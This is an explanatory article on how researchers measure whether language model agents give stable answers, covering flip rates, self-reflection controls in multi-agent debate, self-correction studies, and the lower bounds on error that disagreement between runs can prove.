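# Measuring the answer stability of language model agents without known correct answers or a self-reflection control

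## What answer stability is, and why the correct answer may be unknown

Answer stability is the degree to which a language model gives the same answer when someone repeats a question or alters it in a specified way. Researchers treat it as a rough measure of how reliably a model reasons. It is easy to measure because it only requires asking a question twice, but a changed answer is harder to interpret.

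Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, then answers C when asked again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the change may be due to chance. The second request may have been worded differently, for example as "are you sure?", which invites a change more than a plain repeat does. The conversation may have included new information, such as a search result or another model's opinion. Further reasoning may have corrected a mistake in the first answer, or replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. An observer who sees only B and then C can't tell which of these happened.

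### Flips, reruns and reconsideration

An agent here is any language model that answers or acts over one or more steps, whether alone, with tools such as a search engine, or in discussion with other models. A flip is a change of answer, such as from B to C. The flip rate is the share of answers that change between two conditions, and it means little unless those conditions are stated.

It is easy to detect a changed answer when the answers are single letters, but with free text, somebody has to decide when two answers count as the same. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic score of how far ten answers to the same prompt imply one another, and counted the prompt as consistently answered if the score passed 0.5. By that rule, five models were consistent on roughly 90% to 97% of 270 security questions. In one of the exceptions, the question was whether HTTPS makes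 a website safe. One run of Claude 4.7 answered that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the site's domain, and another answered that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or above for quality, so a user who saw only one would have had little reason to doubt it.

When there are more than two runs, a useful summary is pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of runs on the same question that give different answers. Five runs that produce C, C, B, C, C contain ten pairs, of which four (40%) disagree. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Order* that a simpler measure, whether the answer changed at least once, can only rise as runs are added. An agent that answers C 80% of the time and B the rest will show some change in 32% of two-run tests, 67% of five-run tests and 89% of ten-run tests, but its expected pairwise disagreement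 is 32% in every case.

"Asking again" can mean two things. In an independent rerun, the agent gets the same question without seeing its earlier answer. In a self-reflection control, the agent sees its earlier answer and reconsiders it, with no new information from anyone else. Studies of debate between agents use this control to estimate how many answers would have changed without debate. The two methods can give quite different results. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 198 difficult science questions to GPT-4o three times each, independently, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. When they showed the model an earlier answer and told it to answer again, only 8.8% of answers changed. Replacing "answer again" with "reconsider" raised that to 16.7%. Presumably, seeing its own answer anchors the model, and an instruction to reconsider partly undoes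 the anchoring.

A ground-truth label is the known correct answer to a question, which researchers use to score the agent's answer. With labels, they can sort every flip into one of three correctness transitions. In the opening example, the agent went from wrong to correct if the right answer is C, from correct to wrong if it is B, and from one wrong answer to another if it is A or D.

That last transition is easy to overlook because it doesn't change accuracy. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares a model's answer to a question with its majority answer across several rewordings, and reports one rate for right answers that turn wrong and another for wrong answers that turn right. Neither rate counts a switch between wrong answers, although a separate mismatch rate does. In practice, two wrong answers can differ greatly. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran clinical agents five times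 on identical patient tasks. One of their models, at its more random setting, placed at least one order on 43 of the tasks. On 22 of those 43, the agent failed the benchmark on every run but did materially different things across runs.

### Stability and accuracy are separate properties

The following table shows five runs on a question whose correct answer is C.

| | Answers in five runs | Accuracy | Pairwise disagreement |
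|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | C, C, C, C, C | 100% | 0% |
| Stable and wrong | B, B, B, B, B | 0% | 0% |
| Unstable, right on average | C, C, B, C, C | 80% | 40% |
| Unstable and wrong | B, B, C, B, B | 20% | 40% |

Without the correct answer, the accuracy column can't be filled in. The rest of the table distinguishes the top two rows from the bottom two, but not the rows within each pair. The second row is a stable error, a wrong answer that the agent repeats consistently, and more runs won't show that it is wrong.

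*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula with the same symmetry. It measures consistency on its own, an idea borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time both score 0.36. The score still depends on labels, because p is a success rate. It also ignores movement between wrong answers, so an agent that gave five different wrong answers in five attempts would score a perfect 1. Across 15 models released over 24 months, the paper found that overall reliability, which includes consistency, had improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

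Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions, many of which required it to combine facts from several documents. Of the 94 questions they could analyze, the agent was right in at least 80% of runs on 62. On another 21, it was right in at most 20% of runs and gave the same wrong answer in at least 60%. The remaining 11 were mixed. Someone who trusted every consistent answer would have been misled on about one in four of those questions. The proportion may not carry over to other agents, because the model dates from 2024 and 60% is a loose standard of consistency.

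*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports more extreme cases. Three language models had to pick out the genes that passed a statistical threshold, and they returned nearly identical lists across runs. Some of those lists shared no genes with the reference list from DESeq2, a standard statistical program for this kind of analysis.

### Test-retest and parallel-forms reliability

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because a personality questionnaire has no answer key. They check whether its results are consistent, in two ways. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated administrations of the same test. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between different versions that should measure the same thing. For a language model, the counterparts are agreement between answers when the same prompt is repeated and agreement when it is reworded without changing its meaning.

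Repeating a question is useful even when the user sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic and unannounced model updates can still change the answer.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured both kinds of reliability on a question that has no right answer: whether the model would prefer a sure payment or a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They varied the sure payment from 5 to 15 tokens, offered each amount fifty times, and estimated the payment at which the model was indifferent. Across plain repeats, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and 0.002 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Changing which option came first shifted the estimate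 for Opus 5 by 0.95 tokens and did not change the estimate for Gemini. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as the most stable of the four models in this comparison, but their figures contradict this, since larger numbers here mean more variation. Among OpenAI's models, both kinds of variation mostly shrank between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6. Rabanser and colleagues report a less encouraging trend, perhaps because a long task with tools leaves more room for variation than a single choice between two payments.

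In psychometrics, reliability limits how valid a test can appear, because random error in a measurement weakens its correlation with anything else. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) shows that with a test-retest reliability of 0.40, the highest observable correlation with a perfectly measured outcome is √0.40, or about 0.63. Established human questionnaires commonly reach reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90. However, even a perfectly reliable test can be invalid, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy.

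### Why the correct answer may be unknown

A study can often manage if it lacks only correct-answer labels or only a self-reflection control, but lacking both is harder. If an agent changes its answer during a debate with other agents, a researcher needs labels to tell whether the change did harm or good, and the control to tell whether the agent would have changed its answer anyway.

For some questions, no label could exist. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) study agents that debate policy, politics and city planning, where people may reasonably disagree about the best outcome. Evaluators in these areas tend to rely on consensus instead. Pitre and colleagues object that agents can reach consensus by imitating one another or deferring to one dominant participant, so agreement is a poor substitute for a correct answer.

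The correct answer to a forecasting question is unknown until the question resolves. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Anyone evaluating a forecaster on these questions before then has to use something other than the outcomes.

Nobody knows when a new research question will be answered. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from about three million unanswered questions on the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites and kept 500 that were hard, well defined and at least two years old. Because these questions had no answer key, the researchers built automatic validators to weed out bad answers before human experts looked at the rest. They still needed known answers to test the validators, so they used other difficult questions that had them.

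In live use, labels are missing mostly because nobody has written them. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts requesting lists to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They sent each prompt to each site 50 times from each of two countries, for 60,000 responses in total. Two responses to the same prompt on the same engine named different first items 32% of the time. Many answers are acceptable for a request such as "recommend some board games", so this figure is not an error rate. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues note that an unstable answer may be listing several valid options.

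The same ambiguity affects models that grade other models. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines the model that acts as judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers to open-ended requests. Because it had almost no labels, the study could measure how much the verdicts changed under different instructions, but not which instructions made the judge more accurate. It also could not determine whether verdicts shifted because the prompts were ambiguous or because the judge was erratic.

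Sometimes a task has an answer key, but the key is wrong. An agent that consistently gives the right answer then appears to be making a stable error. Rabanser and colleagues used a simulation of airline customer service in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, including some in the answer key, so they kept only the other 26.

### Why the self-reflection control may be missing

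The most ordinary reason is the extra compute. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that sampling k answers at a step takes about k times as much compute as taking one, so deployed systems favor signals that need less, such as the model's own stated confidence, and leave repeated sampling to offline tests. A self-reflection control adds only one call, but that call can still use many tokens. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, five agents used 3,500 tokens per question on their first answers. Reconsideration raised the average to 4,469, even though the agents reconsidered only the questions on which they had disagreed, about a fifth of the total. That is roughly 4,600 extra tokens for each reconsidered question, more than the average used for the first answers.

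Other studies analyze records of agents that have already finished running. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) re-analyzes two public collections of agent records compiled by others. If the original runs did not include a step in which the agent reconsidered its answer alone, a later analyst cannot add one to the records. Running the agent again may not be possible either. Paleka and colleagues wanted to test an earlier group's forecasters but could not, because the interfaces those forecasters relied on were no longer available.

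Other agents take actions that nobody can replay. After an agent issues a refund or deletes a database, a second attempt starts from a different situation, which may explain any difference in what the agent does. Bellibatlu and colleagues could run their clinical agents 1,000 times only because the benchmark never passes an agent's orders to the record server. The agents issued 189 service requests, and the server held none of them afterwards. In a working hospital, each rerun might have ordered the same test again. Withholding the orders is safe but makes the benchmark less realistic, because the agent receives a success message for any order in a readable format, including orders that the real server would have rejected.

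## What a study with labels and a self-reflection control can show

The debate experiment by Hao and colleagues had both labels and a self-reflection control, so it is a useful reference point for studies without them.

### Three versions of the second round

Hao and colleagues gave five agents 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from law to physics. The agents were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and each answered alone in the first round. All five agreed on 3,860 questions, which left little to debate, so the second round covered only the other 1,040, or 5,200 agent-question pairs.

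Each pair then went through the second round in three parallel versions, all starting from the same first answer.

| Version | What the agent sees besides the question | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection alone | Its own earlier answer | 36.98% |
| Peers' answers | The same, plus the four other agents' answers | 46.85% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | The same, plus the four other agents' reasoning | 50.56% |

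All three prompts included the instruction to "reconsider this question based on the above information". None referred to a majority or implied that the peers might be right, so the prompts differed only in the information they gave the agent.

In the control, more than a third of disputed answers change without any debate. Subtracting the rates suggests that seeing the peers' answers adds about 10 percentage points, and seeing their reasoning adds another 4. Someone who ran only the last version would see half of all disputed answers change and attribute every change to debate.

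Because the versions share a starting point, each pair can be followed separately. In the control, where agents reconsidered alone, the answer changed in 1,923 pairs and stayed the same in 3,277. In 960 of those 3,277 stable pairs, the agent switched to a peer's answer when it saw what its peers had said. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity, and its rate is 960/3,277, or 29.3%.

The same data give both 10 points and 29.3% partly because the 29.3% has a smaller denominator; 960 is only 18.5% of all 5,200 pairs. The rest of the gap arises because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Showing the peers' answers raised the number of flips from 1,923 to about 2,436, a net increase of 513. If at least 960 pairs changed only when peers were visible, then in at least 447 others the agent must have changed its answer alone but kept it after seeing the peers' answers. Some of those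 agents may have kept their answer because a peer agreed with them, and others may simply have varied from one call to the next.

The control also changes how to interpret the adoptions. Agents that saw their peers' answers adopted one of them in 2,141 pairs. In 1,181 of these (55%), the same agent had also changed its answer when it reflected alone. The fact that such an agent changed its answer is therefore not good evidence of peer influence, though its peers may still have influenced which answer it changed to.

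### What the labels add

Hao and colleagues needed the answer key to tell whether a debate was worth running, because flip rates don't show this. A single agent's first answer was correct 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the five agents was correct on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions after they had reflected alone, and on the same percentage after they had read one another's answers and reasoning.

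Reading their peers' reasoning made individual agents more accurate. Presumably much of this improvement came from agents that switched from a wrong minority answer to a correct majority one, which improves the agent's own score but not the result of the vote. The debate used about 7,000 tokens per question, 57% more than reflection's 4,469.

This conclusion requires both the labels and the control. Without the control, the rise from 75.1% to 77.35% would look like a benefit of debate. A study with the control but no labels would show that peers caused extra flips, but not that those flips did not change the group's accuracy. Hao and colleagues also used the labels to sort the 960 adoptions into corrections, new errors and moves between wrong answers.

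The result is limited because the agents were copies of one model and had a single round of discussion. No agent saw its own earlier reasoning in any of the three versions, so in the last one each agent saw its four peers' answers with explanations but its own answer without one. This may have biased it toward their answers. The design also requires agents that disagree. When Hao and colleagues tried it with Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the five copies disagreed on only 67 of the 4,900 questions, too few to analyze.

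### The control is an instrument with settings

The 36.98% depends on how the researchers asked and which questions they counted, as well as on GPT-4o, so it is not simply the share of the model's answers that are unstable.

The re-asking experiment described earlier, which used the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, shows the first dependence. The rates were 22.4% for independent reruns, 8.8% for "answer again" and 16.7% for "reconsider". The last two prompts differed only in the wording of that instruction, which therefore accounts for the 7.9-point difference between them (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 11.6).

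This gives three possible baselines for how much the same model's answers vary on the same questions. If a debate on those questions changed 25% of answers, its apparent effect would be about 3 points against independent reruns, 8 against "reconsider" and 16 against "answer again". When the debate prompt shows the agent its earlier answer and tells it to reconsider, the matching control is "reconsider", because the other two differ from the debate in more than the presence of peers.

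The choice of questions matters at least as much. In the main experiment on GPQA-Diamond, reflection changed 39.24% of answers, more than twice the 16.7% in the re-asking experiment, although agents were told to reconsider in both. The main experiment used only the 105 questions on which the five agents had disagreed, while the re-asking experiment used all 198. This could account for most of the gap, but not all. Even if no answer had changed on the other 93 questions, 39.24% on the 105 would average to about 21% over all 198, still above 16.7%. Chance or differences in the prompts may explain the rest.

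Team size has a similar indirect effect. The reflection flip rate was 42.17% with three agents and 37.49% with nine, even though an agent reflecting alone never sees the others. Team size affects which questions count as disputed, and a question that splits a team of three probably has less stable answers, on average, than one on which a single agent out of nine dissents.

A well-matched control can cancel out some of these influences. When Hao and colleagues reworded their prompts without changing the meaning, the flip rate on GPQA-Diamond fell from 39.24% to 34.64% for reflection and from 46.48% to 41.44% for peers' answers. Both fell by about 5 points, so the difference between them only changed from 7.2 points to 6.8. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the reflection flip rate from 39% to 47%, while strict conformity stayed between 26% and 29%. These shifts in the reflection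 flip rate are a good reason to run the control with exactly the same settings as the debate rather than borrow a baseline from another study.

### When reflection moves more answers than peers do

Using another model's baseline would be even worse. On MMLU-Pro, Hao and colleagues measured a reflection flip rate of 11.91% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.07% for Qwen3-Plus. The gap between the two models also varies by benchmark, and was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, where the rates were 40.33% and 52.87%.

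The Qwen3-Plus results are hard to interpret with this approach. The model changed 74.07% of its answers on MMLU-Pro when it reflected alone, but only 47.83% when it also saw its peers' answers. Subtracting the first rate from the second would give debate an effect of minus 26 points. Yet the model adopted a peer's answer in 169 of the 437 pairs that were stable under reflection, a strict-conformity rate of 38.7%, which is higher than GPT-4o's. Hao and colleagues suggest that peers' answers may narrow the options for a model that otherwise changes many of its answers when asked to reconsider. If so, seeing those answers made the model less volatile overall but also led it to replace some of its steadier answers with its peers'.

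However, the 38.7% is based on only a quarter of the model's 1,685 pairs, which come from 337 questions on which its five copies had disagreed. The same model seemed much firmer in a separate test. Hao and colleagues selected 14,055 cases in which both Qwen3-Plus and GPT-4o had started with the correct answer, and showed each model three anonymous peers who backed the same wrong answer and one who backed the right one. Qwen3-Plus gave up its answer in 2.91% of cases and GPT-4o in 5.05%. A model can therefore change its answers often on questions where its copies disagree but rarely do so on other questions.

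### One reflection call cannot certify an answer as stable

Strict conformity counts an answer as stable if it survives one reflection call. An agent that changes its answer to a question 20% of the time when it reconsiders will still pass that check 80% of the time. It may then change its answer in the debate version for reasons unrelated to its peers, and the analysis will record the change as conformity if the new answer matches one of theirs.

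It is hard to tell how much this inflates the 29.3%. In the most extreme case, all 5,200 pairs would have had the same 37% chance of changing on any call. About 37% of the "stable" pairs would then have changed on the next call without any influence, though not always to a peer's answer. The real chances surely vary a great deal between pairs, which reduces the inflation, but one call per pair isn't enough to tell by how much. More calls would help, because an agent with a 20% chance of changing on each call would keep its answer through five reflection calls only 33% of the time. Hao and colleagues note that their measure can also undercount peer adoption, because an agent that happened to change in the control is left out of the count even if its peers did persuade it.

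One of their follow-up experiments shows that answers can look stable in a single pass and still change on a rerun. They told GPT-4o that its earlier answer had been the correct option, and selected 145 cases in which it kept that answer both when it reflected alone and when it saw a peer's wrong answer. When they ran these cases again with new calls, the model chose the peer's wrong answer in 45.5% of them. The prompts and materials had also changed, so not all of these switches are due to chance.

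The model sometimes agrees with a peer by coincidence, but far too rarely to explain the effect of seeing the peer's answer. In another set of 500 cases, again with an assigned correct answer, the model switched to one particular wrong option 8.2% of the time when it reflected alone and had not seen anyone choose that option. When a peer gave that option as its answer, the model switched to it 63.6% of the time.

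### Separating extra text from relevant text

A self-reflection control omits the peers' opinions, but its prompt is also much shorter than a debate's. If an agent changes its answer in the debate, the peers' arguments may have persuaded it, or the longer prompt may have confused it. A self-reflection control alone can't separate these explanations.

A noise control can do this roughly. It gives the agent as many pieces of reasoning as a debate would, but about unrelated problems. Researchers used it in 2026 with teams of ten copies of a small model. The agents answered, revised their answers in two rounds and then voted. In the revision rounds, they read one another's reasoning (debate), read reasoning about other problems (noise) or worked alone (self-correction). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on hard arithmetic problems (GSM-Hard) and hard multiple-choice exam questions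 (MMLU-Hard).

| Model and questions | One agent, one answer | Debate | Noise | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

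Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 25.6% to 58.8% with debate. But the team did slightly better when its members revised alone, so the improvement comes from revising and voting. The team also did better than in debate when its members read about unrelated problems, so the relevance of the peers' reasoning had no measurable benefit.

The two controls are most informative together for Ministral-3-8B on arithmetic, where debate left it 27.6 points below self-correction. Irrelevant reasoning alone accounted for 17 points of that gap, and reasoning about the actual problem accounted for nearly 11 more. Most of the gap therefore seems to come simply from having other text in the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the differences between debate and self-correction were not statistically significant.

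The noise control has two weaknesses. The agents might have picked up a useful arithmetic technique from the unrelated passages, which were coherent solutions to other problems. The unrelated passages were also shorter than the debate passages. For Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic, a problem used about 13,400 tokens with noise and 18,200 with debate.

A limit on response length can also distort these comparisons. In an early version of the exam experiment, each agent could write at most 350 tokens per turn. By the last round, 82% of the debating Ministral agents ran out of space before giving a final answer. Debate trailed self-correction by 26 points under this limit, and by 3 points after the researchers raised it to 1,024 tokens. All of these models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger ones may not lose accuracy in the same way, since debate and reflection tied when the model was GPT-4o.

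### Self-correction with and without the answer key

Before reconsideration was used as a control, several groups in the early 2020s proposed it as a way to improve answers, and reported large gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of those gains depended on access to the correct answers. In the earlier experiments, researchers had checked each answer against the key and stopped the revisions as soon as it was right, so a correct answer could not be changed to a wrong one.

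Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with up to two rounds of revision. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions with five options each, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing among the options not yet rejected would have produced most of this gain, since it would have fixed half of the errors in two tries and raised accuracy to about 88%.

When Huang and colleagues stopped using the answer key and let the model decide whether to keep its answer, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round and recovered only to 41.8% after two. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds, whereas it had risen to 97.5% with the key. Researchers can safely use labels to score the final answers, but if the procedure that produces those answers also uses labels, the result no longer shows what the model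 can do alone.

In the same paper, the choice of feedback instruction again made a large difference. After one round on GSM8K, Llama-2's accuracy dropped from 62.0% to 43.5% with one instruction and only to 58.0% with another. Huang and colleagues also compared debate with a majority vote over independent answers. With nine GPT-3.5 responses per question, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K and voting reached 88.2%. A self-reflection control would not reveal this gap, because debate can beat self-reflection and still be less accurate than voting with the same number of responses.

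Later work has found that self-correction without labels can help, depending on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the results. The gains were largest on logic puzzles that ask for true and false values that satisfy a formula, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. On these puzzles, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and at most 2.1% of all answers went from correct to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on some other tasks.

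At least one gain in that study looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. On a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it abandoned more than three-quarters of the answers it had originally got right. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its clue on about 99% of turns when asked to revise, and its score went down. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a warning of a problem with the prompt or the task. The revision rate is one of the few diagnostics here that can be measured without labels.

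The largest of these comparisons, Zhang's (2026) *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, examined 29 models with downloadable weights and found less favorable results. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. Zhang also gave 11 models five instructions to reconsider the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, with a neutral request to double-check lowering it the least. Instructions that pushed the model to switch answers did more harm than good.

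Some of the variation between studies follows from how accurate the models were to begin with. Zhang expresses the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − A) × R − A × H

where A is the initial accuracy, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of correct answers that it spoils. On the reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B had an A of 89.3%, an R of 35.0% and an H of 5.4%, for a loss of 1.1 points. With the same R and H but an initial accuracy of 60%, it would have gained almost 11 points. A strong model has few errors to repair and many correct answers to spoil, so reconsideration can make it less accurate even if it repairs errors far more readily than it creates them.

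Even a flip rate of zero needs checking. In Zhang's results, OLMo-3-7B had 533 correct answers on GSM8K before revision and 533 after it, with no flips in either direction. The prompt asked the model to reply with KEEP or CHANGE. The model explicitly chose KEEP 869 times, and the scoring software kept the old answer by default in another 432 cases.

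## What can no longer be concluded when both are missing

A researcher without labels or a self-reflection control can still count how many answers changed and how often separate runs disagreed. From these counts, the researcher can calculate the minimum number of errors an agent made, but can't tell whether changing its answers improved its accuracy.

### A flip rate leaves the direction open

When an agent answers the same questions twice, its accuracy can change only through flips to or from a correct answer:

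change in accuracy = wrong-to-correct share − correct-to-wrong share

The flip rate (the share of answers that changed) and the change in accuracy are both measured over all answers. If a researcher knows only that the flip rate is f, accuracy may have risen by as much as f (if every flip corrected a wrong answer) or fallen by as much as f (if every flip replaced a correct answer with a wrong one). A flip rate of 10% is consistent with any change in accuracy from a 10-point loss to a 10-point gain, and the range widens as more answers change.

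In the reflection data from Hao and colleagues, agents reconsidering alone changed 1,923 of 5,200 answers. That flip rate by itself was consistent with anything from a 37-point loss in accuracy to a 37-point gain. With the labels, the researchers could see that 727 flips corrected an answer, 452 made a correct answer wrong, and 744 replaced one wrong answer with another. The net gain of 275 answers raised accuracy on the disputed questions by 5.3 points, from 36.9% to 42.2%.

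That gain doesn't mean the agents were good at spotting their mistakes. They changed 23.6% of their 1,918 initially correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 22.2% of their 3,282 initially wrong answers. They were slightly more likely to lose a correct answer than to fix a wrong one, so accuracy rose only because they started with many more wrong answers than correct ones.

*MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, reports the opposite result. Across five models, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233, for a net loss of 2.1%. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as expected if models have more correct answers to spoil on easy questions. In about 70% of the cases where a model abandoned a correct answer, it had first identified a problem that didn't exist. The flip rate alone would not have distinguished this experiment from the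 one with the gain.

Flips can even continue indefinitely without changing accuracy. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the reasoning behind Zhang's formula to many rounds. If the repair rate R and the spoiling rate H stay fixed, accuracy settles at R / (R + H). The theory applies to each question separately, but as a rough illustration, the average rates from GPT-4o's reflection would make accuracy level off at about 48%. From then on, roughly 11% of answers would go from wrong to correct in every round and another 11% from correct to wrong, so the flip rate alone would not show that accuracy had stopped changing.

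*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) defines separate measures for how many answers change, how many change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, and the net benefit. Only the first can be calculated without known correct answers.

Without the control, there are no reflection answers to compare with the debate answers, so a study without labels also loses a loose limit on the peers' effect on accuracy. The equation holds for any two sets of answers to the same questions, so a researcher can use it to compare agents that debated with agents that reflected alone. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, individual accuracy on the disputed questions reached 45.9% after agents read their peers' reasoning, 9.0 points above where they started but only 3.7 points above reflection. A study with the control but no labels could count how often the debate and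 reflection answers differed, and conclude that the peers' effect on accuracy was no larger than that share in either direction.

### Disagreement proves a minimum of error

Disagreement does reveal something about the level of accuracy. If a question has exactly one correct answer, two different answers to it can't both be right. Every pair of runs that disagree therefore contains at least one error, which means that at least half of the answers in those pairs are wrong. Averaged over all pairs of runs,

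average error ≥ ½ × pairwise disagreement

For questions with only two possible answers, *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) gives an exact version: average error equals half the disagreement plus the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong. With more than two options, a pair can also disagree because both answers are wrong in different ways, and the full equation has three parts:

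average error = ½ × disagreement + share of pairs with the same wrong answer + ½ × share of pairs with two different wrong answers

Without labels, only the disagreement term of the error rate can be measured. The other two terms can together be much larger, as in GPT-4o's reflection data. When each agent's first and second answers are treated as a pair, disagreement contributes 18.5 points to the error rate, repeated wrong answers 34.8 points and switches between wrong answers 7.2 points. The total of 60.5% matches the average of the error rates before and after reflection. A researcher without labels could have proved only that the error rate was at least 18.5%, less than a third of the real figure.

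In the re-asking experiment on 198 science questions, where 22.4% of pairs of independent runs disagreed, the same rule gives an average error of at least 11.2%. Looking at each question's most common answer gives a slightly better result. At most, the runs that gave this answer are all correct, and every other run must be wrong:

average error ≥ 1 − average share of the most common answer

The three runs disagreed on 62 of the 198 questions. A two-to-one split contains two disagreeing pairs and a three-way split contains three, so the number of disagreeing pairs implies that 53 questions split two to one and nine split three ways. At least one answer is wrong on each of the 53 questions and at least two are wrong on each of the nine. At least 71 of the 594 answers are therefore wrong, which gives a minimum error rate of 12.0%.

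With three runs, the two methods differ only when all three answers differ, so the improvement is small, but it grows with more runs. If ten runs split six to four, 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, and half of that rate gives a minimum error of 27%. Using the share of the most common answer raises the minimum to 40%, because at most six runs can be right. If five runs give five different answers, the two minimums are 50% and 80%.

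This method calculates the minimum error by treating the most common answer as if it were correct. If that answer is wrong, the true error is higher. The method also can't identify which answers are wrong. With few runs, the minimum tends to be too low, because the most common answer usually makes up a larger share of a small sample than it would of many runs.

Both minimums depend on there being one correct answer. That may not be true in MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges choose the better of two chatbot responses or declare a tie. Its human experts agree with one another about 80% of the time. If every comparison has one right verdict, the experts must be wrong at least 10% of the time on average. But some comparisons may have no single right verdict, and we can't tell from the disagreement alone which explanation is true.

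Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, shows that such conclusions are possible even from very limited records. In one example, GPT-4 and the creators of MT-Bench each graded 25 comparisons. The creators preferred the first response 5 times and the second 10 times, and declared 10 ties. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. Using only these totals, not the individual verdicts, Corrada-Emmanuel calculates that no possible answer key would make both graders more than 46% accurate on all three kinds of verdict. A user who required 50% accuracy on each kind would know that at least one grader had failed, but not which one. As with the experts, this conclusion holds only if an answer key exists.

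When answers differ on a matter of opinion, it usually doesn't mean that one of them is wrong. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, studied debates on political and social questions and treated a change of position as neither right nor wrong. Likewise, the 32% disagreement among search engines' first recommendations, described earlier, doesn't prove that 16% of the recommendations were errors.

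### Agreement sets no maximum

High agreement does not prove low error. Repeating the same wrong answer produces as much agreement as repeating the correct one, so an agent that always agrees with itself could in principle be wrong about everything.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, prove a version of this for two models that judge whether claims are true. They present claims in opposite pairs, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this certainly share an error, even if we don't know which claim is true. But if both models accept that 61 is greater and reject that it is less, their answers are consistent and wrong. The verdicts alone can't reveal this error, because the same verdicts would be correct if the other claim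 were true.

Contradictions therefore prove a minimum amount of shared error, but no method that uses only the verdicts can prove a maximum below 100% without further assumptions. Gorbett and colleagues measured the gap between this minimum and the actual error in 15 open-weight models, after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes too often. On three of their datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, depending on the dataset and the adjustment. Contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11% false. On a fourth dataset, of simple factual statements, less than 3% of the jointly accepted claims were false. Agreement can apparently be trustworthy on easy material, but the researchers needed labels to identify where it was.

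The debate experiment has an equally large blind spot. Hao and colleagues collected 24,500 first-round answers, of which 6,094 were wrong. The disputed questions account for 3,282 of those errors. The other roughly 2,812, about 46%, must come from the 3,860 questions on which all five agents agreed. Disagreement cannot prove any error on these questions, although about 14.6% of the answers to them were wrong.

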